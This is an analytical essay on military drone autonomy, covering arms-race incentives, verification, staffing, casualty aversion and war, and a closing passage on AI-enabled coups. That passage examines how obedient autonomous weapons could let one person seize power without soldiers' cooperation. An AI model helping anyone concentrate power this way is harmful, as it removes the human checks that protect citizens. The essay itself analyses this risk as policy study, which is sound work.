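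However, the change from 4 to 2.5 accounts for accidents only when a state removes its operators alone. Accidents should also lower a state's score when both sides remove their operators, perhaps by more than 1.5 points, since Altmann and Sauer see great danger in automated forces meeting each other. Subtracting 1.5 points would lower the score for mutual removal from 2 to 0.5. A would then score higher by keeping its operators (1) than by matching a rival that had removed its own (0.5), so it would no longer be under pressure to match.

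The argument therefore assumes that leaders fear defeat more than a disaster that harms both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this with a hypothetical example in which leaders accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because they see a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. The example concerns superhuman AI weapons, which are far more advanced than today's drones. It also leaves out the rival's response. If two states each ran an independent 10 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 percent, and neither would necessarily have gained a lead.

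The value of removing operators first also depends on how long the lead lasts. An article in Lawfare about AI competition in general argues that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often helps competitors catch up. Altmann and Sauer make a similar point about autonomy, which is software and therefore easy to copy or steal. Suppose the scores in the table are yearly and the rival catches up after two years. Over ten years, a state that removes its operators first would score 4 twice and 2 eight times, for a total of 24, compared with 30 under mutual restraint. Moving first would beat mutual restraint only if the lead lasted more than five years. Easy copying makes autonomous weapons likely to spread once one state starts, but it also gives a patient state less reason to start first if it expects its rival to wait.

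### Why trust is difficult

States that do not trust each other have often relied on inspection, but inspectors would have trouble telling a remote-controlled weapon from an autonomous one. According to Altmann and Sauer, the two may look identical from outside, and changing one into the other may take no more than a click on a checkbox. Counting weapons or measuring their features would not reveal the difference. Inspectors would have to examine the software, which no state would allow. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection.

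An army could learn a little more in battle by jamming an enemy drone and watching what it does. If the drone turns back or circles, it probably needs an operator's approval to attack. If it still attacks, it may have chosen its own target, or it may be using last-mile autonomy to reach a target that a person chose before the link failed. The test also can't help a state that has to decide in peacetime.

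States could tell each other what their weapons do, but *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) observes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether they have used such weapons without human oversight. Judging how good a rival's autonomy is may be harder still. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a state can count its rival's aircraft and tanks but has no comparable way, short of fighting, to tell whose swarming software is better.

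Altmann and Sauer suggest checking after an attack instead. Every relevant weapon would have a "glass box", a secure record of the data that passed between the weapon and its operators. If another state suspected an illegal attack, the accused state would have to give the encrypted record to an international organisation.

The risk of exposure might deter cheating, but the scheme suits large reusable drones better than small ones. An FPV drone would normally destroy its recorder when it struck. Its control station could keep a copy of the data, but the copy would end when the link failed, and drones are most likely to attack without approval after that point. Sauer (2021) still argued in *Stepping back from the brink* that regulation was imperative, because the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweighed its military benefits.

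Rivals sometimes promise restraint that they cannot easily verify. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. This promise is easier to believe than one about small drones, because a state that handed nuclear decisions to software would endanger itself at least as much as its rival. A single mistake by a small drone does far less damage, and attacking without human approval may bring an immediate advantage. The nuclear agreement is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a similar promise about drones.

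### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong description. He says that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military spending on it is too low to count as a race. He uses a definition by Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races, in which competition leads two or more rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development for defence in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7 percent of its defence budget.

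In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre still said the competition was "clearly not an arms race", and gave a figure of about 1 percent. He attributed the figure to work Bloomberg had done a couple of years earlier, so it is weak evidence about spending in 2026.

Spending is a poor measure of whether states are removing operators. If removing the operator can be as simple as ticking a checkbox, an army could do it on thousands of drones at almost no cost. A state could also spend heavily on AI for maintenance or logistics and still keep a person in charge of every attack.

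Scharre accepts much of the reasoning behind the prediction. He calls the competition a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke matching steps. He also warns of an "arms race in speed" that could push people out of decisions. He disagrees more about what follows, because he thinks states can still reduce the danger through better testing and by showing each other that they value human control. He advises them not to talk of an arms race, because a state that believes it is in one may take shortcuts on safety. In the game, such talk would also lower each state's estimate of *p*.

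In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) do use the term "race dynamics", by which they mean pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. Scharre also describes this danger, so the two accounts differ more in vocabulary than in the expected effects of competition.

Scharre also expects the change to be slow. In 2025 he thought it would be several decades before swarms fought along an entire front too fast for people to intervene. He estimated that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps closer to ten. These estimates are compatible with competition eventually removing the operator, but they make it much harder to argue that this will happen within a few years.

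### Whether commanders would give up control

Commanders have their own reasons to keep operators. A drone that attacks friendly troops or is wasted on a burnt-out vehicle is a bad weapon whatever the enemy is using. Scharre reported in 2025 that senior American officers wanted people in the loop, and that Chinese officers he had spoken to also wanted supervisory control. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that armed forces have a reason to keep a person as a safeguard, because autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene.

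The history of air defence supports the commanders' case. According to Scharre, armed forces have had automatic modes for decades but have not used them widely in combat. So a mode meant for exceptional cases can remain exceptional for a long time, contrary to the last step of the argument. But an exception for jammed drones would be used far more often than one for ships under missile attack, because drone crews in Ukraine routinely face jamming, while a warship's crew may go years without facing a mass missile attack.

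Wanting control also doesn't guarantee caution. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people, and the Pentagon continued with the aircraft. Armed forces accept some accidents in return for a capability they value, and may underestimate the risks of a new capability. In the game, the prospect of accidents restrains a state only if its leaders consider them before choosing.

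Commanders who were losing might also give up control reluctantly. In May 2016, Work asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made worse but faster decisions. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that what works on the battlefield will ultimately decide how armed forces change, and that they often cannot know what works until they fight.

### What the argument needs to be true

This view assumes that approval would remain a bottleneck even after an army reorganised its people. In the example above, three operators could have dealt with all ten targets in a minute. An army would not need three operators for every ten drones all the time, because a shared pool could take requests from whichever drones had found targets. Approving attacks may also take less training than flying, so an army short of pilots may still have enough people to approve them. But a pool would not help drones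 that had lost their links to operators, so jamming is a stronger reason to remove approval than a shortage of staff.

Drones also have to choose targets well enough that the benefit of extra attacks outweighs the mistakes. This is doubtful for many uses at present, because the Carnegie Endowment judges that drones still need their pilots, and because finding a hidden soldier is harder than following a route.

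The case is better for some targets than others. Scharre thinks that a swarm attacking enemy radars under heavy jamming might have to be autonomous. He sees less need for autonomous weapons that target people, who move slowly enough for an operator to keep up, although he grants that jamming in Ukraine provides a military reason for those too. Soldiers can also escape a weapon that attacks tanks by climbing out of their tank, which wouldn't protect them from a weapon that attacks people.

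Interceptor drones seem even better suited to autonomy than drones that attack radars. A Shahed has nobody on board, and hitting the wrong one does no harm, though an interceptor could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft it mistook for a Shahed. Competition could therefore lead armies to remove the operator from much of air defence while still wanting a person to approve attacks on infantry.

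## The view that autonomy moves people to other jobs

Removing the operator from a drone does not necessarily make a force smaller. Sceptics argue that unmanned units still need many people to arm, repair, transport and protect the machines, and that new machines create new kinds of work. If they are right, an army that relies on software to make up for poor recruitment will still need about as many people, or more, with different skills.

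*Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (Watling, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. In June 2022, Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at RUSI, accompanied a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that wanted to fly a camera drone over Russian positions. The drone was autonomous, but eight people had to drive into no man's land, set up a communications array and stay there for several hours. The team needed an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. The mission also needed electronic warfare specialists to survey radio signals before the flight and analysts to study the pictures.

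Watling also imagines an infantry squad of 12 that becomes more lethal, but not necessarily smaller, when it receives a small drone and a tracked robot with a machine gun. Two of its three teams have to stay as they are, because the robot cannot assault a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners. The robot could do much of the third team's shooting, and in tests such robots have suppressed targets better than human gunners. But Watling has seen them keep firing at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate, so a soldier has to stay with the robot, and a second soldier has to stay with the first in case he is wounded. The drone operator should not be alone either, because he can't watch his surroundings while he looks at a screen.

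This reasoning depends on the dangers of working close to the enemy, so it applies less to crews who launch interceptors far behind the front. Watling accepts that an army can need somewhat fewer people if it groups its robots together. For example, two soldiers could oversee all of an anti-tank platoon's attacks. But others have to keep watch while those two sleep, and the robots need mechanics, electronics technicians, people who can fix software, and a recovery vehicle with its own crew. During trials in Britain and the United States, Watling saw autonomous vehicles drive into ground too soft to support them. He gives no headcount for a platoon with or without robots, so it is unclear how much of the saving in personnel this extra work would cancel.

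General James Rainey, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, claimed the opposite in Military Times' *Don’t ditch soldiers for machines, combine them, Rainey says* (2023), saying that the right combination of people and machines "drops logistics tail", meaning it reduces the support a unit needs. He gave no figures either.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) describes how pilots of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis unit control drones from thousands of kilometres away, while ground crews they may never meet are still at the line of contact to deploy the drones. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in the unit, warns that automated launch from ground robots creates technical problems and needs more people, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a report by the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka. The summary gives no numbers or reasons, though a robot that carries a launcher presumably needs people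 to drive, load and repair it. Lesin does not oppose autonomy in general, and he sees interceptor drones moving towards "fire and forget", in which the operator does nothing after launch.

### More flying hours and no fewer people

The US Air Force has the longest record of how drones affect staffing. According to CSIS, its Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in the 2017 fiscal year, about six times as many as all its crewed surveillance aircraft combined. Yet the number of people working on surveillance flights did not fall, because commanders used every extra hour. In 2016 General Herbert Carlisle, the head of Air Combat Command, called their demand for drones "insatiable".

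The drones did not replace crewed flights either. The Global Hawk does much the same work as the U-2, a crewed spy plane. By 2015 the Global Hawk fleet was flying more than 32,000 hours a year, but the U-2 fleet was still flying 16,000 to 17,000, as it had in 2010, so the Air Force had to staff both.

These totals do not prove that a drone needs more people than a crewed aircraft for the same amount of work. The average Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours in its busiest year, compared with 400 to 800 for most crewed surveillance aircraft. Personnel for each Reaper cost about as much as for each F-22 fighter, but much less per flight hour than for the crewed surveillance aircraft. The Air Force got more surveillance per person, but it then asked for so much more surveillance that it needed no fewer people.

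Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, who ran Air Force training, said that it takes about 10 people to operate one drone at any given time, compared with 1.5 per aircraft in crewed aviation (Pawlyk, 2018, *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*). But 1.5 is far too low to include mechanics, so he was probably comparing a drone's wider staff with a crewed aircraft's pilots. Congressional Budget Office estimates, which include support and overhead staff for both, put the Reaper towards the low end of the staffing range for Air Force aircraft, though they leave out civilians and contractors.

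The comparison also depends on where the aircraft has to operate. Lieutenant General James Slife, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command, wanted an armed aircraft to support small units in isolated places. According to Niles, in *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander*, Slife doubted that the Reaper was suitable. The Reaper needed a longer runway than its crewed rivals, a ground crew for take-off and landing, and another crew to run a mobile air conditioner that cooled its electronics.

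CSIS blames staffing policy more than technology for the lack of savings. The Air Force wrote in 2009 that it had used personnel models for crewed aircraft to set staffing levels for its drones. It also required Reaper pilots to be officers, while the Army let enlisted soldiers fly a similar aircraft. In September 2019, 20 percent of the Air Force's drone pilot posts and 28 percent of its sensor operator posts were unfilled.

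This explanation suits General Atomics, the Reaper's maker and the brief's sponsor, because it implies that the customer could use fewer people without buying a different aircraft. The cost figures are less of a concern because they come from an Air Force database. Staffing policy is also only a partial explanation, since most people in a combat line do not operate the aircraft.

### What automation could save on a combat line

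CSIS recommends that one operator control several aircraft where possible. Three combat lines need 60 operators in mission control, 20 for each. If one crew could fly three Reapers at once, 20 operators could cover all three lines, about 13 fewer per line. Fully automatic take-off and landing would remove the need for the six operators at the forward base.

| Change | Operators saved per line | Share of 108 people | Share of 170 people |
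|---|---|---|---|
| One crew for three aircraft | 13 | 12% | 8% |
| Automatic take-off and landing | 6 | 6% | 4% |
| Both changes | 19 | 18% | 11% |
| No operators at all | 26 | 24% | 15% |

Both changes together would cut the smaller total by about 18 percent but the larger one, which probably includes video analysts, by only 11 percent. Even these reductions depend on one crew being able to cope when two of its aircraft find something at once. Removing every operator would still leave about three-quarters of the smaller total.

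Automating support work could therefore save as many people as automating the flying. A line has at least 55 maintainers, and cutting a third of them would save about 18 people. CSIS suggests using AI to predict when parts will fail, which it thinks may be a more productive near-term use of AI than improving how weapons operate. But mechanics would still have to replace the parts, at least until robots could do it.

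According to Watling, Reapers at first seemed to reduce the number of people needed, but the Air Force then noticed that their sensors could collect far more than the crew was looking at. By the 2010s, up to 150 people worked on a single patrol. Automated analysis has since reduced the number of analysts, but a patrol still needs far more people than earlier reconnaissance aircraft did.

Other support jobs may follow. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, by SCSP, an American technology and national security think tank, estimates that AI could affect about 46 percent of the work in sustainment, which includes supply and maintenance, but only 33 percent in the combat arms. Those estimates are for officers, who do more planning and paperwork than mechanics. SCSP also does not expect AI to replace the Army's people.

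### Support personnel in a small-drone unit

Operators make up a larger share of a small-drone team than of a Reaper line, so one-to-many control might save more people there. In the three-person FPV team that RSI Europe describes, the pilot and the navigator are operators, and the third member is an explosives engineer. But small-drone teams also rely on many other people in their unit, as the published organisation of Russia's Rubicon force shows.

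Rubicon's standard combat unit, the detachment, grew from 149 posts in early 2025 to 474 in 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* counts 54 attack teams in each detachment, supported by 124 people in signal, maintenance, medical, ordnance and general support sections.

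| Part of the detachment | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack groups (54 teams) | 247 | 52% |
| Reconnaissance group (8 teams) | 35 | 7% |
| Radar, electronic warfare and signals intelligence teams | 29 | 6% |
| Headquarters | 39 | 8% |
| Maintenance | 46 | 10% |
| Ordnance | 26 | 5% |
| Transport, vehicle recovery and general support | 25 | 5% |
| Signals | 15 | 3% |
| Medical | 12 | 3% |

Maintenance accounts for 10 percent of the detachment's posts, compared with more than half on a Reaper line, so cheap drones need fewer mechanics. The attack and reconnaissance teams fill about half of the posts. If two-thirds of their members are operators, as in RSI Europe's team, operators make up roughly a third of the detachment, compared with a quarter of the Reaper line.

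If each FPV team could fly three drones at once, a third of the detachment's 46 teams could keep the same number of drones in the air. The 46 teams fill 160 posts, so cutting the other two thirds would save 107 posts, or about 23 percent of the detachment. But somebody would still have to attach explosives to just as many drones. If the detachment cut only pilots and navigators, it would save about 61 posts, or 13 percent. As a share of the whole unit, the saving could therefore be larger or smaller than the 18 percent for a Reaper line.

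Many of these planned posts are empty. In spring 2026 Rubicon had about 5,000 people out of an authorised 9,000. About 1,150 of the 5,000 worked outside the combat units, in headquarters, research, training and support, so a count of one detachment misses some of the people who support it.

Rubicon's growth also moves people between jobs directly. It may take drone teams from ordinary regiments, which probably leaves those regiments with weaker reconnaissance and fewer drones. Russia planned to nearly double its unmanned forces during 2026 by recruiting 68,000 people and transferring 10,000 from elsewhere in the military. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects more transfers if recruitment falls short, as it had each month. Russia also wants to fly many more drones, so the expansion doesn't mean that each drone needs more people. Still, it shows that a country can automate parts of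 its drone force and need tens of thousands more people for it.

### What former pilots would do

In *Building the Army's Human Advantage*, written for the Modern War Institute research centre at West Point, Lucas Ziller (2026) argues that AI changes the skills soldiers need without removing the need for skilled soldiers. As software takes over navigation, target recognition and data processing, soldiers move from flying single drones to supervising several and checking the software's recommendations. They also manage the network that connects the drones and use what the drones find to make tactical decisions. Ziller complains that American soldiers often operate drones as an additional duty, and he wants the Army to make drone operation a career with its own training and promotion.

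General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, said in October 2026 that the Army was introducing drone and robotics specialties and "the force structure to match", according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026). The Special Forces' training chief thinks autonomy requires more than pilots and mechanics, Tucker reports in *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (2026).

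These new specialties show that the work is changing, but not whether the total number of personnel will rise. One technician who keeps software up to date for a hundred drones could replace many pilots, while a technician for every squad would add thousands of people. Ziller is also mainly concerned with quality, so his argument would fit an army that trains fewer people to a higher standard just as well as one that grows.

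### Cutting ships' crews too early

Under a policy called optimal manning, the US Navy cut the crews of many surface ships between 2003 and 2012, expecting technology and better working methods to reduce the work. GAO reported in 2017 that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel, and that some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week. Navy officials blamed the extra maintenance costs partly on the smaller crews, and also on longer deployments and other causes. The Navy later restored some of the posts.

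The Littoral Combat Ship is a closer parallel to an unmanned system, because the Navy designed it around automation and a core crew of 40. Contractors and shore staff were supposed to do much of the maintenance that a larger crew would do at sea. The Navy raised the core crew to 50 for the first long deployment, in 2013, but GAO found that sailors still slept about six hours a day, below the Navy standard of eight.

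The Navy had removed people before their work was gone. The remaining sailors and people ashore took on some of that work, and some was put off until it required more expensive repairs. A drone unit could make the same mistake if it removed pilots who also loaded batteries, stood guard or repaired radios. The comparison is limited, because a warship's crew has to run a ship at sea for months, fight fires and keep watch at night, while a drone unit can send a damaged drone to a workshop or throw it away.

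According to Andreessen Horowitz's *Keeping the Drone Swarm Alive*, GAO has warned that the Navy's plans for ships with no crew do not account for the infrastructure they need. The Navy expected to spend about $4.3 billion on 21 uncrewed surface and undersea vessels, not including other costs over their lifetimes. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in defence companies, so it has a reason to highlight problems that new companies could solve. But an uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to fix a pump, so every repair has to wait for a port or another ship.

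### More output from the same people

Supporters of autonomy can accept most of this evidence and still disagree with the sceptics, because an armed force may want more output from each person rather than fewer people. Kwast complained about the staffing of drones, but his aim was "more ISR [intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance] for less people". The Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigns up to five bombers to one pilot to keep its other pilots free for other missions, so it can fly more raids with the same number of people.

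The combat line shows how the same software can serve either purpose. An air force with 60 lines of 108 people each has 6,480 people. If automation saves 19 people per line, the air force can keep flying 60 lines and release 1,140 people, or keep everyone and fly 73 lines if it has enough aircraft. The second choice increases flying by over a fifth, but a sceptic who looks only at the total number of people would see no benefit.

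In some cases the number of people could rise along with output per person. Suppose a Rubicon detachment kept all its pilots and used software to fly three times as many drones. If its ordnance and maintenance sections had to triple in size to prepare and repair the extra drones, the detachment would grow from 474 people to 618. Lesin's warning about extra people would then be correct, but each person would account for 2.3 times as many flights as before.

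A two-week US Army Research Laboratory simulation offers some support for this for ground forces. Thirteen soldiers ran a formation with a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and several drones, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). They reported no growing strain as their missions became more complex. But simulated vehicles do not need track repairs or towing out of the mud, which is the labour that Watling says planners forget.

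Greater output per person weakens Watling's conclusion. He was responding to military leaders who said that robots would make up for falling troop numbers. If 89 people can run a patrol that used to take 108, a smaller force can fly as many patrols as before. But it may need to fly more if its enemy adopts the same software and uses the gain to send more drones. A force that used its own gain to cut personnel would then fall behind. The enemy would be adding to the insatiable demand that CSIS found among American commanders.

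### Data that would decide between them

Armed forces rarely publish the figures needed to settle the disagreement. The most useful comparison would be between two similar units doing the same task, one with one-to-many control and one without. It would count everyone involved, including analysts, contractors and workshop staff outside the unit, and measure output in hours over the target, successful attacks or deliveries. It should last at least a year, because the Navy's experience suggests that the effects of neglected maintenance take time to appear.

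| What happens after automation | People per unit of output | Total people |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs only move | About the same or higher | About the same or higher |
| The force does more with the same people | Lower | About the same or higher |
| The force shrinks | Lower | Lower |

The figures for American surveillance drones best fit the second row, though they compare drones with crewed aircraft rather than drones before and after automation. The evidence from Ukraine is incomplete. The battalion that reportedly doubled its deliveries with multi-drone control doubled its output per person if it and its workshops stayed the same size. The gain was much smaller if it needed twice as many people to load and repair the drones.

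The Air Force could provide a better test soon, as satellite control of take-offs and landings makes the operators at forward bases unnecessary. Staffing records before and after the change would show whether those posts disappeared, moved to mission control or were used to support more flying. To tell these outcomes apart, the Air Force would also have to publish the hours flown and the number of mechanics, analysts and contractors for each line.

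## The view that armed forces should keep people by choice

Some people argue that armed forces should keep people in combat even if machines could replace them, because a government that risks its own soldiers' lives has a reason to avoid war. Sceptics of automation, by contrast, expect armed forces to keep people because machines still need them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue for this view in a position paper for a machine-learning conference, and they present no new data. Three of them work at Harvard and one at MIT. They have a professional stake in the subject because they fear that governments in an arms race would restrict AI research.

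### How fewer casualties could lead to more wars

When a country sends soldiers abroad, some of them may die, and the public may turn against the war. If machines take the soldiers' place, fewer people on the attacking side die and the government loses less public support. It may then start wars that it would otherwise have avoided.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. They think the danger would remain, and would grow as the weapons improved, because better machines could replace more soldiers. Software improvements that might reduce mistakes, another common objection to autonomous weapons, would therefore increase this danger.

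Total deaths depend on the number of wars as well as the deaths in each. Suppose a typical invasion kills 1,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 9,000 other people. Replacing all the attacking soldiers with machines would reduce deaths per invasion from 10,000 to 9,000. If the number of invasions then rose by more than about 11 percent, more people would die overall.

According to this argument, a strong state that attacks a weak one with machines instead of soldiers faces less opposition to the war at home. The weak state can no longer deter an invasion by threatening to kill the invader's soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians.

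Between rivals of similar strength, the main danger is small clashes. Either side may be more willing to start one if it risks only machines, and a small clash can grow into a larger war.

### Whether casualties restrain governments

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research showing that casualties can reduce public support for leaders who backed military action. It also cites studies suggesting that people care more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties. Both could be true if people accept casualties in a war they think is worth fighting. Casualties would then restrain governments most in wars whose purpose the public doubts, which probably include many attacks by strong states on weak ones.

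NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 shows how much governments can value their own troops' safety. According to *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022), about 500 civilians died, but NATO lost nobody in combat. Olsthoorn quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook, who pointed out that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. Even with mostly crewed aircraft, a strong state could already fight some wars at little risk to its own people.

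Casualties probably restrain a government less if it does not face a free press or competitive elections. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite very heavy losses. But even a government that can ignore public grief has to replace the dead, and machines could remove that need.

### Whether remote weapons make force more likely

Lin-Greenberg cites several studies that found American presidents, national security officials and the public were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. A survey experiment can isolate this preference by giving similar groups the same story and changing only the weapon. In a hypothetical example, 45 percent support a strike by crewed aircraft and 55 percent support the same strike by drones, so changing the weapon produces majority support. Even a real gap of that size would not prove that drones cause wars, because a government might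 have attacked without majority support, or might still hold back for other reasons.

Governments' use of drones is more direct evidence. Olsthoorn notes that drones have made targeted killings possible in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where the attacker was not at war and would not have sent crewed aircraft. A drone strike may kill fewer civilians than a strike by a crewed aircraft, but it kills more than no strike at all.

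This evidence is stronger for small strikes than for invasions, because drones can kill people in a town but cannot occupy it. An invasion without soldiers would need machines that could replace infantry, and the ground robots Watling watched could get stuck at a farm gate.

Some evidence also supports the prediction that weaker opponents will retaliate in other ways. A Pakistani Taliban commander, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate, claimed that every drone attack brought him "three or four suicide bombers", mostly from the victims' families.

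### What happens after a drone is shot down

Lin-Greenberg tested the danger of escalation with seven war games, played by 28 people with military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

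The four drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force, and none recommended a military strike. One player summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew was only 1 in 35. The MC-12 also costs about four times as much as the Predator, but the teams that lost an MC-12 discussed the crew and never mentioned the cost.

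Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot was rescued, so the difference did not depend entirely on a death.

Some real incidents follow the same pattern. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that having someone on board would have made "a big, big difference."

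The games have limits. All the players were planning for the American military, and elected leaders might respond differently. The players dealt with a single loss, and Lin-Greenberg expects patience to run out if an enemy keeps shooting drones down. In another war game, he found that players might be more willing to attack a rival's drone because they expected little retaliation. The main games also tested how a country reacts to losing a drone, and a country whose people had died in a drone strike might be much less restrained.

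*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether they lead to more or fewer large wars depends on the size of each change. Suppose crewed aircraft would lead to 10 clashes in a decade, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming a larger war, for an average of one larger war. If drones tripled the number of clashes and cut the risk from each to 3 percent, the average would fall to 0.9. If they cut the risk only to 4 percent, it would rise to 1.2.

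The war games therefore weaken the argument about rivals of similar strength but do not refute it. They are less relevant to attacks by strong states on weak ones, because a weak state may be unable to escalate much.

### What removing the operator adds

A Reaper pilot in Nevada is out of the enemy's reach whether he flies one drone or ten. Replacing him with software would not take anyone out of danger, so it would hardly make a war politically easier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that their argument also applies to weapons under strict human control, if they replace people on the battlefield. Much of the effect they fear therefore comes from remote control.

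Removing operators would still reduce casualties where operators work near the enemy. In a Ukrainian FPV team, software could replace the pilot and the navigator, but the explosives engineer would remain exposed.

The larger effect would probably be to limit the size of a remote force. A government that wanted to invade with 10,000 remotely controlled machines might not find enough volunteers to operate them. It might then need conscription, which can be unpopular even when conscripts work far from danger. With autonomous machines, the government would not have to find those operators, though it would still need support personnel.

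Removing operators also removes witnesses who watch attacks on a screen and can report a crime or tell commanders that a weapon does not work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that very few people might know about a secret campaign fought by autonomous weapons, and that leaders might overestimate what the weapons could do.

### What the proposed remedies would protect

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armed forces to keep a meaningful human presence wherever autonomous weapons fight. Soldiers could work alongside the machines or operate separately in the same area, but no combat formation would consist entirely of autonomous weapons. Manufacturers would not design these weapons for battlefields without friendly troops.

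They also want countries to agree on levels of autonomy and decide which are acceptable. Their ideal is a ban on any weapon that makes a lethal decision without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. They cite a 2020–21 Ipsos survey in which about 61 percent of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons. The result suggests public support for limits, but the survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

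Requiring soldiers to be present, and so in danger, keeps war politically difficult. Limiting autonomy is meant instead to keep human judgement in decisions about attacks. A force can adopt either policy without the other.

| Example | Are the force's own people near the fighting? | Does a person decide on each attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV team | Yes | Yes |
| Reaper flown from Nevada | The crew is not, though ground staff abroad may be | Yes |
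| Soldiers beside a robot that chooses its own targets | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons launched from a distant base | No | No |

Armed forces could also meet a requirement for human presence with a token number of soldiers. Twenty soldiers accompanying 1,000 machines might satisfy the rule, but their loss would reduce support for a government far less than the loss of a battalion would. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not say how many people would be enough.

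Their other main remedy is disclosure. Governments would publish detailed reports on what their autonomous weapons can do, where the weapons were used and what resulted. Independent monitors would work inside command centres, and journalists would have access too. This would expose nobody to enemy fire, but it depends on governments revealing information that they have military reasons to hide.

### Soldiers who can refuse orders

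People in an armed force can also restrain their own government by refusing to obey it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this protects democracies against a seizure of power. A leader who wants to overthrow the constitution needs soldiers' help, and in established democracies most soldiers stay loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If autonomous weapons that obeyed one person replaced these soldiers, that person would not need anyone else's support.

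A leader might succeed in a coup without automating the whole military, using a modest number of obedient machines, if the rest of the armed forces hesitated. In past coups, 150 soldiers were enough in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana, because other forces did not intervene.

Davidson and colleagues discuss machines that are far more capable than today's drones and could replace human soldiers completely, but part of their argument also applies to simpler weapons. Current military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. Removing the operator leaves no one with that responsibility unless someone else takes it over.

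Someone might reply that a few human supervisors could preserve part of the check. Suppose a plotter needs 100 armed drones, and each operator he approaches has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting him.

| Drones per operator | Operators the plotter needs | Chance that at least one reports him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | More than 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 1 | 5% |

With ten drones per operator, the check is weaker but still useful. Requiring a second person's approval for each group of drones would double the number of people involved to 20 and raise the chance of a report to about 64 percent. In practice the chance would be lower, because a plotter would choose people he trusted, and ten loyal followers are much easier to find than a hundred. Supervisors would also need to know enough about an order to recognise it as illegal.

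Armourers and mechanics could also refuse to help, but someone who loads a drone may not know where it is going and would have no say in what it does after launch.

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to carry out a coup, which would forbid the arrangement in the last row of the table. They also want autonomous military systems to refuse illegal orders, but they recognise that armed forces may be reluctant to let a weapon refuse an order that a commander insists is legal.

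Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard, since soldiers carried out the coups in Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana. Replacing them with machines that reliably obeyed the law might make some coups harder. But a country would need great confidence in the machines, and in whoever could change their software, before it gave up the protection of needing many people's cooperation.

### The duty not to expose soldiers to needless risk

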